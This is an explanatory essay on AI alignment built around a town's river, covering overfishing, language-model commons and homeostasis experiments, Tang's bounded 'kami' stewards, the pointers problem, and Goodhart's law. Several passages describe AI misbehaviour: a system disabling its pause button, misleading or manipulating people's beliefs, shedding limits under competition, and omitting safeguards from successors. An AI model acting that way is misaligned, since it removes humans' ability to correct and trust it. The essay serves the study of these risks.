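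Suppose the town's river can hold 10,000 trout, and a stock of N trout grows by 0.4 × N × (1 − N ÷ 10,000) in a year. Growth is greatest at 5,000 trout, when anglers could take 1,000 a year indefinitely. But if biologists overestimate that growth by a tenth and set the quota at 1,100, the stock shrinks from 5,000 to 4,900 in the first year and then falls faster and faster. After ten years there are about 3,900 trout, after 20 about 900, and in year 22 the anglers catch the last of them.

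The Canadian biologist Peter Larkin attacked the goal of taking the largest sustainable catch in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977). He argued that fishing this hard leaves a stock with few older fish, so it depends on the latest young and can't easily survive a run of bad years. Where boats catch several populations together, a fishing rate that suits the most productive population can wipe out less productive ones. Species also eat each other and compete for food, so nobody can take the maximum from all of them at once. The largest catch also isn't necessarily what fishing communities or anglers want.

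The town could instead set a limit and let anglers catch only the trout in excess of 6,000. In a normal year they would get 960, which is 4% below the maximum. In a bad year they would catch fewer, or none, and the stock could recover. If the biologists had overestimated the growth rate, the anglers would notice smaller catches long before the trout disappeared. International law has moved in a similar direction. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 treats the fishing rate that gives the maximum sustained yield as a minimum standard for setting limits, and requires countries to keep the risk of exceeding those limits very low.

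A system that maximises catches won't necessarily overfish. The mathematician William Reed showed in 1979 that, in simple models with one species, leaving a fixed number of fish in the water and catching the rest often gives the largest long-term catch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), the ecologist Carl Boettiger's group tested whether a learning system could discover good rules for itself. They trained one to set fishing quotas and compared it with the known mathematical optimum. They also applied the approach to records of Argentine hake, whose numbers fell for decades while fishing continued. The system would have set lower quotas and eventually closed the fishery until the stock recovered.

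The group's *Pretty darn good control* (2023) compared learning systems with two traditional rules, which were to catch a constant share of the fish or to leave a constant number in the water. In the two most complicated simulated ecosystems, the learned policies did significantly better than leaving a constant number. A single fixed limit may therefore be too crude when species affect each other, and a system that pursues a higher score can do better if it has a good model. The researchers had a good model because they wrote the simulations. Larkin's managers also had models, but their main problem was that real fish populations didn't behave as the models predicted.

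### Language models that can't stop

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), language models also played fishers sharing a simulated lake, and a run succeeded if the fish stock lasted 12 months. All seven open-weight models in the comparison, from the Llama and Mistral families, emptied the lake in the first month. Each fisher caught 20 tons but could have caught 120 over the year with restraint.

More capable models did better when other researchers repeated the experiment. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept fish in the lake for the full year, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and all the Llama models failed. Telling each fisher to consider what would happen if the others acted as it did helped several weaker models last longer. Poor reasoning may therefore explain the early collapses better than any drive to maximise.

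*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested limits more directly by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini a series of simple 100-step tasks, with ten runs of each. In one task, both models usually kept a single level near its target while random events pushed it up or down. In another, they had to do the same for two independent levels, each with a target of 100. The model could raise a level by choosing an amount to consume, but it had to wait for random events to lower a level that was too high.

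With two levels, the models often behaved sensibly for a while and then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps but ended with one of them 227 above. In another, it began adding 15, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount by five, with a few interruptions. By the end, the level was 10,978 above its target. A thermostat's rule, which adds the shortfall when the level is low and nothing otherwise, would have avoided this.

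The models also received a reward at each step, which fell when a level went too far in either direction. A system trying to maximise the reward would therefore have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models may fall back on a habit of maximising, but they also suggest that a model may continue the pattern of its own recent answers. The second explanation seems more likely for the run that rose in fives, since 15, 20, 25 is the sort of sequence a language model would continue.

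In another task, the models had to divide ten units between two goals at every step. More was always better, but each extra unit brought a smaller benefit. Claude 3.5 Haiku soon gave everything to one goal and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A plain sum of the totals would score this run as highly as a perfectly balanced one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training with plain sums may partly cause this behaviour, and they recommend scores with diminishing returns. Reminding the models to balance the goals improved the results but didn't prevent every failure.

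The researchers wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, so they did not report how often each happened. Both models were small and date from 2024, and the fishing experiments suggest that stronger models might perform better. But a model that interprets a range correctly may still not stay within it over months. A town that wants to keep its oxygen between two values might do better to use ordinary software for routine control and a language model to help people choose the values.

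### A steward for one river

Audrey Tang and Caroline Green want limits on the AI system itself as well as on its readings. Their *6-Pack of Care* (2025) describes small AI systems that each look after one place or community. Tang calls them *kami*, after the Shinto spirits that may belong to a particular river, forest or tree. A river's kami would look after the health of that river and the relationships around it, and would not aim to run the forest. If its community no longer needed it, people could switch it off "with no regret".

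Tang doesn't expect AI systems to be modest by nature, so *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind, proposes caps on resources, expiry dates, agreements not to expand, and a new democratic decision before any system takes on a wider task. Tang's slogan is to build for "enough", not forever. For the river, the town might allow its system a fixed budget, control of three sluices and a two-year term. Part of the aim is good relations between people, so a system that met every chemical limit but turned the farmers against the anglers would be failing at its job.

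A system whose goals cover only one river could meet its limits by piping sewage into the next valley. Tang's answer is *federation*, in which the stewards agree on common rules, as countries do in trade treaties. Tang also favours *subsidiarity*, solving each problem at the most local level that can handle it. A regional system would then step in only if the two towns couldn't settle the dispute over the pipe themselves. These arrangements resemble ordinary river politics, which has had mixed results.

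In comments under Tang's talk, an AI safety researcher who writes as plex objected that systems with limits look unstable once they become very capable. The two continued the discussion in a recorded conversation in 2025. One of plex's arguments was that competition favours systems with fewer limits, because the companies that run them will earn more and so gain money and influence. A system that spends resources on looking after people will fall behind one that doesn't, and a rule requiring such care will produce the cheapest version that satisfies it. Finding out how far a competitor had loosened its limits would also take more effort than hiding it.

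Tang replied that governments have restricted profitable technologies before. When countries agreed to phase out CFCs, industry didn't have perfect substitutes ready, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Tang also thinks that businesses want systems they can steer, and that if defence becomes easier than attack, communities with limited systems could hold out against an unlimited system. plex thinks CFCs were an easier case because substitutes cost little, whereas nobody has held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. Detection was also easier. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air, but they can't find an unlimited AI system that way.

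The argument about competition is weaker for a single town, which has one river and no rival steward trying to take control of it. But the town still has to choose a supplier for its system. If one supplier's steward needs a council vote to spend more and another's finishes the job without asking, many councils will be tempted by the second.

plex also argued that a capable system may not keep its limits even if nobody competes with it. A system that can improve itself tends to gain influence, and one that helps to build its successor may leave out whatever made it safe. Tang proposes practising on today's systems, such as the algorithms that recommend social media posts, and moving on only when people can control them. If the next step proved impossible to take safely, a well-coordinated society would stop there. plex agreed that this would be a good outcome but called it very ambitious.

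They also disagreed about measurement. Tang suggested local dashboards that would show, for example, how polarised a community was from minute to minute, so that everyone could see when a system was acting against people's wishes. plex thought this might help for a while, but that a sufficiently capable system could learn to satisfy the measures, and people might then suffer in ways they hadn't known were possible without the dashboards showing it. plex argued that measures reliable enough for such a system would have to come from something like a solution to moral philosophy.

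Tang thinks that moral philosophy is fairly easy if it only has to cover one community, and that neighbouring communities can then negotiate a wider agreement. plex found this plausible for each community but worried that something harmful could spread across all of them while looking fine within each one. In the river valley, each town might keep its stretch of the river within its limits while the migrating salmon, which need every stretch, slowly disappeared.

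## Which human values can be written as physical conditions

A town can tell an AI system how deep to keep its river for barges and how much oxygen the fish need. Its residents may also want a beautiful valley, fair shares of the water, and to stay free while the system runs the river. Critics argue that some values are not states of the world, which is true of some of these wishes but not all.

Some wishes refer to physical things, such as a barge skipper's wish for two metres of water. Others refer to things in people's picture of the world, and nobody can measure those until someone works out which physical facts, if any, they correspond to.

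### Values that refer to people's models

A *latent variable* is a quantity in someone's model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred before they found it with a telescope. Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position from oddities in the orbit of Uranus. He later explained oddities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Both planets played the same role in his model, and only further observation could show which was real.

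John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly functions of latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound. They want these things to actually go well, not just to appear to. A mother wants her son abroad to be happy, not just to look happy in his photographs. But "happy" is a variable in her model of the world, and it may not match any physical quantity. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who wants ghosts to be really happy. If ghosts don't exist, no arrangement of the world can satisfy that wish.

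The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model of the world. Wentworth thinks an AI system that uses the person's model will inherit that person's mistakes and predict badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about.

Asking people what they value doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines a system that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. A genocide is under way in some of these worlds, but few of the pictures show it, so the system learns that people want genocides to stay out of the news. People could rank the system's possible actions instead, but they would have to foresee the consequences. Observing people's choices doesn't solve the problem either, because someone may care about strangers whom none of her choices will ever affect.

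Another researcher commented under the essay that nobody should impose a general solution from outside, because what to do when something a person believed in turns out not to exist depends on that person's wishes. A woman who burns incense for ghosts may also do it because her grandmother did, and she might continue after she stops believing in them. People revise their picture of the world all the time, and the commenter thinks AI systems should learn which ways of revising it people would approve of. This makes the ghosts less puzzling, but the answer then comes from people's judgement and can't be measured with an instrument.

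Some latent variables clearly do correspond to something. Even an alien could notice that trees resemble each other, Wentworth points out, and that examining one helps to predict the next. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a concept is certain to translate between two models. Suppose two flasks hold pure water from the same well-stirred tank, and X₁ and X₂ are complete physical descriptions of what is in each. The temperature, Λ, meets two conditions, at least very nearly:

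- Anyone could work it out from either flask alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
- Once they know it, nothing else about one flask helps them to predict the other.

An observer with a completely different theory of water would therefore still have a variable that matched temperature. According to the paper, such variables don't always exist, and the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately.

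A goal can also depend on a pattern that might not hold. Wentworth has since given the example of a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. Hens usually form a rough ranking, in which each hen pecks only those below it. If the hens pecked each other in circles, there would be no third place and the farmer's goal would have no content. A few exceptions wouldn't matter, because an approximate ranking is enough. Without a ranking, the farmer could try to make the hens form one, or ask himself why he wanted the hen to be third. A resident who wants the river to go back to "its natural course" may have the same problem, since many lowland rivers wandered across their valleys before people straightened them.

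Even when a variable is real, developers may be unable to train a system on it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that a training objective can't depend directly on anything the developers can't observe. For a drone, that includes the true size and shape of the objects in front of its camera, even if the drone's own model represents them correctly.

One approach would be to look for the human concept inside the system's model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers translating a capable model's concepts into human ones with a linear map, roughly a set of weighted sums. It cites evidence that AI models often represent human concepts in this form. But it assumes that the translation would be exact for a very capable system, and a town would want that assumption tested before relying on a machine's internal representation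 of "the farmer is content".

### Keeping "diamond" fixed when the physics changes

Making as much diamond as possible is a standard example in alignment research of a goal that can be defined in precise physical terms, without reference to values such as beauty or consent. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and scores the system by the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

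The article *ontology identification* explains why even this goal may not stay fixed. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They give the system a model in which atoms are basic objects and carbon is type 6. Its goal counts the type-6 objects bonded to four others. Experiments then show that atoms have parts. A sensible person would say that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would go on making diamonds. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* and offers no formula for it. A system that could imagine only worlds of basic atoms would instead explain the experiments by supposing that a giant computer, itself built from basic atoms, was simulating nuclear physics. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer.

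*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) offers a partial method, in which the system looks for translations in both directions between its old model and its new one. It can test them by converting a situation from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and converting the result back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program then searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

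In de Blanc's example, a machine wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares. It discovers that there are five. The best of ten searches produced this translation:

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |

The fifth square gets the full score of the old fourth, so the machine goes to the right-hand end, as most people would want. The example works well partly because the machine can detect when it is at an end. If its goal had been to stand on the second square, the same translation would give a score of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one, although nobody had decided that the middle square should count for half. The method is also too slow for large models, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc.

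De Blanc rejects defining the goal by sensor readings, because people care about the world outside and the system might manipulate its sensors. Such a definition would avoid the problem, though, since the readings keep their meaning when the theory changes.

Some rebinding decisions are about values. Once the system's model of physics includes neutrons, the system has to decide whether a diamond can be made of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. People who learn that minds consist of parts have to decide what they owe to a creature with some of those parts. Oxygen was an easier case. When chemists discovered its heavier isotopes in 1929, nobody had to rethink what fish need, because the isotopes behave almost identically.

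A new technique is more likely than new physics to make a river target ambiguous. Suppose a town wants 30 species of invertebrates in its river. Geneticists have split *Gammarus fossarum*, a European freshwater shrimp, into many lineages that look alike, so a new DNA test might raise the town's total with no change in the river. Someone would then have to decide whether the lineages count as separate species.

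New options can make a concept hard to apply, just as new facts can. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred and use whole planets to defend the ant hills on Earth. The ants might have liked to live on those planets in slightly different hills, but they don't know what a planet is. In another, a council of humans argues about what the ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that any version of this would satisfy the ants. A target for oxygen is less vulnerable to new options, though it too could fail if someone engineered fish that don't breathe.

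### Measuring how life feels

Well-being is hard to state as a physical condition because part of it is how life feels. Some writers on alignment think this part is a physical quantity too. They call it *valence*, meaning how good or bad an experience feels, and compare it with temperature. People built crude thermometers long before they understood heat, and they could improve them because the liquid was responding to something real. If valence is real in the same way, better instruments might eventually let an AI system serve well-being directly. Those instruments would also keep working in situations that nobody had described in advance, which a written specification may not.

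Some of the best evidence that human values can be written as physical conditions comes from research on pain. *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager et al., 2013) describes a pattern of brain activity that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 94%. But the researchers found the pattern by heating volunteers' skin and asking how much it hurt, so it can't show that those reports are right.

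Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) claim in *Extinction Risks from AI* that concepts such as "happiness" rest on abstractions that are difficult to ground in fundamental physics. They say the same of "humans" and "being alive", so on their view well-being differs from some medical goals only in degree. *The pointers problem distilled* goes further and says that someone's inner experience of happiness is data that nobody can acquire. That seems less defensible, since friends often guess each other's moods correctly and scanners can detect pain fairly well.

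Early makers of thermometers had no independent temperature to check against. In the 1840s Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other across their range. Researchers can try something similar with feelings by comparing people's reports with their heart rate, facial muscles and brain activity. *Measures of Emotion* (Mauss and Robinson, 2009) reviews such methods and finds that they often agree only loosely. This suggests that nobody has yet built a measure of valence as good as even a mediocre thermometer, though it doesn't refute the idea that valence is physical.

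Even with a perfect instrument, people would still disagree about what to aim for. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to do things, not only feel as if they had. A system scored on the valence of the town's anglers would score equally well by giving them a good day's fishing or a drug with the same effect. People who think well-being is only pleasant experience may accept the drug, but others will see it as a terrible failure despite the excellent readings.

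Most researchers use the simpler method of asking people. Britain's statistics office asks them how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. The answers reflect people's own judgment of everything that matters to them, including things no official thought to measure. But one person's 7 may be another's 5, and equal gaps between numbers may not represent equal differences in satisfaction. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in a second town half the people answer 3 and half answer 8. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first town looks more satisfied. But if 3 and 6 are accurate and an 8 really stands for twice as much satisfaction as a 6, each 8 should count as 12, which raises the second town's average to 7.5. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that many published comparisons depend on untested assumptions of this kind.

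Health indicators avoid those assumptions, but they don't measure happiness. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods at intervals. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. An AI system that used medical records as its measure would rank the patients far below the healthy people, while one that used moods might assign no value to giving the patients new kidneys.

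### Measuring freedom in bits

What a person can do depends partly on roads, money and locked doors, so freedom may look easier to measure than happiness. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should increase people's power, by which they mean the range of goals that people can attain. For each goal g that a person might have, the system estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it, allowing for human error and for what other people do. The person's power is

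W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where ζ is a number greater than 1, which they set to 2 in their experiment. The result is in bits, so each extra bit is worth a doubling of the options. The table applies the formula to a farmer whose possible goals are different futures for his land.

| What the farmer can bring about | Sum of V² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| one future, with certainty | 1 | 0 bits |
| either of two futures, with certainty | 2 | 1 bit |
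| any of eight futures, with certainty | 8 | 3 bits |
| either of two coin tosses, each between two different futures | 4 × (½)² = 1 | 0 bits |

The last farmer has a choice, but he has no more power than he would have without one, because he can't rely on any result. A system that pursues this score therefore has a reason to make people's lives more predictable.

A system trained to increase people's power doesn't need to know what they want. Heitzig and Potham put a person behind a locked door in a small simulated world and trained a system to increase that person's power. In all five training runs, the system fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without any information about where the person wanted to go.

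The system combines people's power by adding up −2^(−W) for everyone, where W is a person's power in bits, and then makes a further adjustment that spreads power over time. If a farmer falls from one bit to zero, his term drops from −0.5 to −1. A neighbour who already has one bit can never gain more than 0.5, so no increase in his power can make up for the farmer losing his last choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the same approach for whole populations, again relating power to any conditions a person might want.

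The number of bits depends on how the designer divides up the possible goals. If the farmer's goals are to keep the farm or to sell it, he has one bit. If the designer lists eight breeds of cow as eight separate ways of keeping the farm, the farmer has 3.2 bits, although nothing in his life has changed. The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a similar problem in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). Communist Albania had banned religion but had few traffic lights, so a count of forbidden acts might rank it as freer than Britain. People think Britain was freer because worship matters more than driving straight across a junction. A measure of freedom needs a judgement about which goals matter, or it will miss much of what people mean by freedom.

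False beliefs are another difficulty. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might mislead people about each other's behaviour if this helped those people reach their goals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies conversations with AI assistants, treats people as disempowered to the extent that, among other things, their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. This can happen even when their abilities stay intact. An assistant might subtly pressure someone into believing that economic needs should override environmental protection. That person could still attain as many goals as before, but would be choosing among them according to somebody else's priorities.

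A person may also have many options only because a powerful system allows them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree. Heitzig and Potham's system would usually leave its pause button working, but it might disable the button if it estimated that its help was valuable enough. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system could plan as if it might one day start behaving randomly or working against people, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

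Like consent, V(g) depends partly on things that never happen, so no sensor can measure it for a goal that nobody pursues. The system has to predict what would happen if the farmer tried to sell, or sued the council, and its prediction is only as good as its model of the valley.

### Twelve values compared

The table gives rough verdicts on expressibility, measurability and robustness. "Partly" means that a physical condition covers some of what people mean by the value.

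| Value | Expressible? | Measurable? | Robust? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little lead in drinking water | yes | yes | mostly | Lead itself does the harm, but samples must come from the taps people use. |
| Child survival | yes | yes, with good records | mostly | Death is a clear event, but a system could move sick families out of the area. |
| Quiet nights | mostly | yes | partly | A meter records loudness, while residents may love the church bells and hate a softer hum. |
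| Biodiversity | yes, once people choose a definition | partly | no | Definitions disagree, and unwanted species can raise the total. |
| Human health | mostly | mostly | partly | Many illnesses leave physical signs, but the line between illness and ordinary life is partly a judgement. |
| Well-being | partly | partly | no | Instruments depend on people's reports, and people disagree about what it includes. |
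| Beauty | only with the viewers included | by asking them | no | The same view can move one person and bore another. |
| Freedom of choice | yes, given a list of goals | poorly | doubtful | It depends on options that people never take and on which options matter. |
| Autonomy | only with the person's history | poorly | no | The same choice can come from reflection or from manipulation. |
| Dignity | only with social meanings included | poorly | no | The same act can honour a person or humiliate them. |
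| Fairness | only with a chosen principle and often a history | partly | no | People disagree about the principle, and results don't show how they came about. |
| Wildness | only with the river's history | partly | no | Controlling a river to make it wild defeats the purpose. |

Lead levels and child survival work well as objectives because what we can measure is close to what people value. People want less lead in their water because lead harms the body, and they want children to live for its own sake. Both objectives can still fail if a system controls the measurements or changes who lives in the town, but actually reducing lead or child deaths will usually help.

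Biodiversity is hard to write as a physical condition because it is a *contested concept*, one that people define in different ways for good reasons. Suppose one river has ten species of fish, but 91% of its fish are roach and each other species makes up 1%. A second river has five species, each with 20% of the fish. The first river has twice as many species, but it scores lower on another index ecologists use, which divides 1 by the chance that two randomly chosen fish belong to the same species. That index is about 1.2 for the first river and 5 for the second. Both measures are correct, so the town has to decide whether it cares more about rare species or about an even balance.

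Fairness has this problem too. Suppose three farms of 100, 50 and 30 hectares must share 90 million litres of water in a drought. Equal shares would give each farm 30 million litres. Shares by area would give them 50, 25 and 15. If farms with older permits take their water first, the first farm might take its usual 60, the second the remaining 30 and the third nothing. The farmers could use a meter on each pump to enforce any of these rules, but the meters can't help them choose one. The last rule also depends on history, since it needs a record of who received which permit and when.

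Beauty and quiet depend on someone's point of view, but researchers can measure the part that people share. In *Using Deep Learning to Quantify the Beauty of Outdoor Places*, Seresinhe, Preis and Moat (2017) used public ratings of more than 200,000 photographs of Great Britain to train a system that predicts how scenic a place will look. A town could use such ratings to avoid putting an ugly pumping station on a popular river bend. The ratings would be less useful for protecting a bend where a family scattered a grandfather's ashes, because it may look dull to everyone else.

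Autonomy and wildness depend on history. A vote for the river plan, like a farmer's signature, looks the same whether the resident thought it over or an assistant manipulated her. A physical description can express autonomy if it includes that history, but somebody still has to find out what happened. The US Wilderness Act of 1964 describes wilderness as land "untrammeled by man", and the philosopher Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) compares a restored landscape to a forged painting. A system that adjusted the sluices every hour could reproduce the floods and low flows of a free river exactly, but the river would still be under its complete control. The system could make the river wilder by leaving the sluices open for good, but it could then no longer guarantee the readings.

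Dignity depends on what acts mean to people. A nurse who washes a patient may be caring for him or humiliating him, and the difference may be whether she asked first, a joke she made to a colleague, or what his religion teaches about being touched by a stranger. A camera could record the scene, but a viewer would have to know the patient and his background to judge whether the nurse had respected his dignity.

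### Conditions that are necessary but not sufficient

Values near the bottom of the table still have physical requirements. A farmer locked in his barn is not free, and a river with a dam every mile is not wild. A condition is *necessary* for a value if the value can't be present without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the value. A depth of two metres is both necessary and sufficient for the skipper. An unlocked barn is necessary for the farmer's freedom but not sufficient, because he may be too frightened to leave.

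Instruments can often prove that a value is absent even when they can't prove that it is present. For example, a gauge can show that the bend of a river where a family fishes has run dry, but it can't measure whether the bend still matters to them.

Meeting the necessary conditions makes success more likely, but how much more depends on how the system chooses among the plans that meet them. Suppose there are 100 possible plans for the valley, of which 60 meet every measurable requirement for treating its residents with dignity, and only 20 of those 60 actually treat them with dignity. A plan picked at random from all 100 has a 20% chance of being one of the 20, and a plan picked at random from the 60 has a 33% chance. But a system that picks the cheapest of the 60 may do much worse than 33%, because treating people with dignity takes time and staff.

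Fewer conditions are also strictly necessary for a good life than it might seem. Even good health isn't, since a patient on dialysis can be content. A system that enforced health might treat people against their will, which would damage their autonomy. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, although only the person fasting could have eaten. Body weight doesn't distinguish the two, so a system that pursued a target weight might force-feed the person who is fasting. A specification could instead require that both have food within reach, and let each decide whether to eat it.

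## What happens to physical measures when they become targets

A system that force-feeds a man who is fasting meets its target weight without doing him any good. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is false, since the targets for CFCs and sulphur dioxide worked well and a depth gauge still shows the depth after depth becomes a target. To judge whether its own target will hold up, a town needs to know how and when measures fail.

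### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. The simplest, called *regressional* failure, comes from luck. Suppose the town takes one water sample at each of 200 spots and puts its bathing beach at the spot with the cleanest result. That spot is probably clean, but its sample was probably lucky too. If luck and real cleanliness vary by equal amounts, a spot that tests 20 points better than average is really only about 10 points better. This failure affects every inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest kind to beat, because a statistician can allow for the luck. The town would then expect the water at its beach to be less clean than the sample showed, but it would still choose the same spot.

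*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which people observed it. In most rivers a higher daytime oxygen reading is a good sign. But algae give off oxygen in sunlight, and a reading of 150% of saturation usually means a thick bloom that will use up oxygen after dark. A system that maximised the midday reading might therefore feed the algae. The failure can also come from a model that is too simple. Biologists who survey streams with gentle currents may find more trout where the flow is stronger and fit a straight line to their results. That line can be roughly right for those streams but badly wrong for a flow strong enough to wash young fish away.

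In *causal* failure, the system's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Soil that washes off fields clouds the water and buries trout eggs, so clear streams tend to have more trout. If the system adds a chemical that makes the soil sink, the water clears but the eggs stay buried. This can happen even if everyone understands the river correctly. The link can also break harmlessly. If the system keeps the soil on the fields, the water clears and the trout recover, but the town can no longer use clarity to find the streams that need attention, because all of them are clear.

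*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own goals. Suppose the town pays £1 for every dead signal crayfish, an American species that has invaded English rivers. Some residents may start breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about a bounty on snakes in colonial India. People can also exploit a measure when there is no bounty. If the town gives grants to farms beside the cleanest stretches of river, a farmer can keep his cows away from the water during the week of sampling.

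*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind hardly seems to be what Goodhart meant. Both complaints are fair. The farmer with the cows breaks a causal link just as the chemical does, but on purpose. The distinctions still matter in practice, because taking ten samples instead of one reduces the effect of luck but does nothing about a farmer who knows the sampling dates.

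### When further optimisation helps and when it harms

Even a flawed measure may be worth pursuing up to a point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask what happens beyond that point, using the equation

M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score of a plan, G is its true value and ξ is the error. They model stronger optimisation as accepting only plans with higher and higher scores. The outcome depends mainly on the *tail* of the error, which means how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

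For example, suppose the town's system can choose from an enormous number of river plans whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table gives the average true value of the plans that reach each score, for three kinds of error. The errors all have a standard deviation of 10, so the correlation between score and true value starts at about 0.94 in each case. Normal errors follow a bell curve. Exponential errors become rarer more slowly as they get larger. With the power-law error used here, doubling the size of a large error makes it only eight times rarer.

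| Lowest score accepted | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 120 | 97 | 90 | 86 |
| 150 | 98 | 90 | 75 |
| 200 | 99 | 90 | 67 |
| 500 | almost 100 | 90 | 56 |

A perfect plan scores 200 if the error is 100, and a worthless plan scores 200 if the error is 200. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 200 is so much less likely than an error of 100 that it practically never occurs, so a high score remains good evidence of a good plan. If errors follow a power law, an error of 200 is only eight times less likely. Nearly every plan that scores 200 then gets its score from a huge error, and its true value hardly matters.

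El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the failure *weak* if further optimisation is useless, as in the exponential column, and *strong* if it does harm, as in the last column. In the last column, the average peaks at about 91 and then falls back towards 50, so even a town that selects as hard as possible does no worse than if it had picked a plan at random.

They suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and value, selecting fewer than roughly the top half of the plans can be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is approximate. For the power-law column it gives a limit of about the top 35%, whereas the average true value keeps improving until about the top 9%. But the general warning holds, since even a correlation of 0.94, which most ecologists would be very pleased with, gives no protection in that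 column.

These results assume that the size of the error does not depend on the true value. That seems wrong for a river, where a plan that diverts sewage around the probe gets an excellent score but has terrible results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the worst plans have the heaviest error tails, the average true value can fall without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of true value.

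Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine such dependence in two cases. If value and error both follow bell curves, and the value varies more than the error, the true value keeps rising with m, the lowest score accepted, however the two are related. They call this failure *benign* because results keep improving even as the correlation between score and true value disappears among the top scorers. In the other case, large errors go with low true values, and the true value falls towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling m divides the true value by 4 if b is 3 and by 16 if b is 5, so the true value falls faster with the lighter tail, and lighter tails are not always safer.

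Whether real errors have heavy tails is an empirical question. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback produces heavy tails, and illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends content to a user. The score underestimates how much past recommendations shape what the user wants. Across 100,000 versions of the system, score and true value had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the highest true value available was 56,539. They don't claim this proves that the same thing happens in practice.

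Maier and colleagues use these theorems to argue that strong failure is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Avoiding it would require errors with thinner tails than the goal, and they think this unlikely when the error can grow in any respect that the score leaves out. Nobody can check the error's tail, because that would require a measure of the true goal. The argument is weaker for some physical targets, because in the theorems the score can rise forever, while a target such as ammonia below 0.6 mg per litre has a stopping point. The town then has to worry about how the system reaches 0.6, and there is a good deal of evidence about this from people who had to meet similar targets.

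### Altering the reading

When a physical measure becomes a target, the people responsible for meeting it can falsify the reading, improve conditions only where and when someone is measuring, or meet the target honestly but make something worse that nobody measures. Each of these problems needs a different response.

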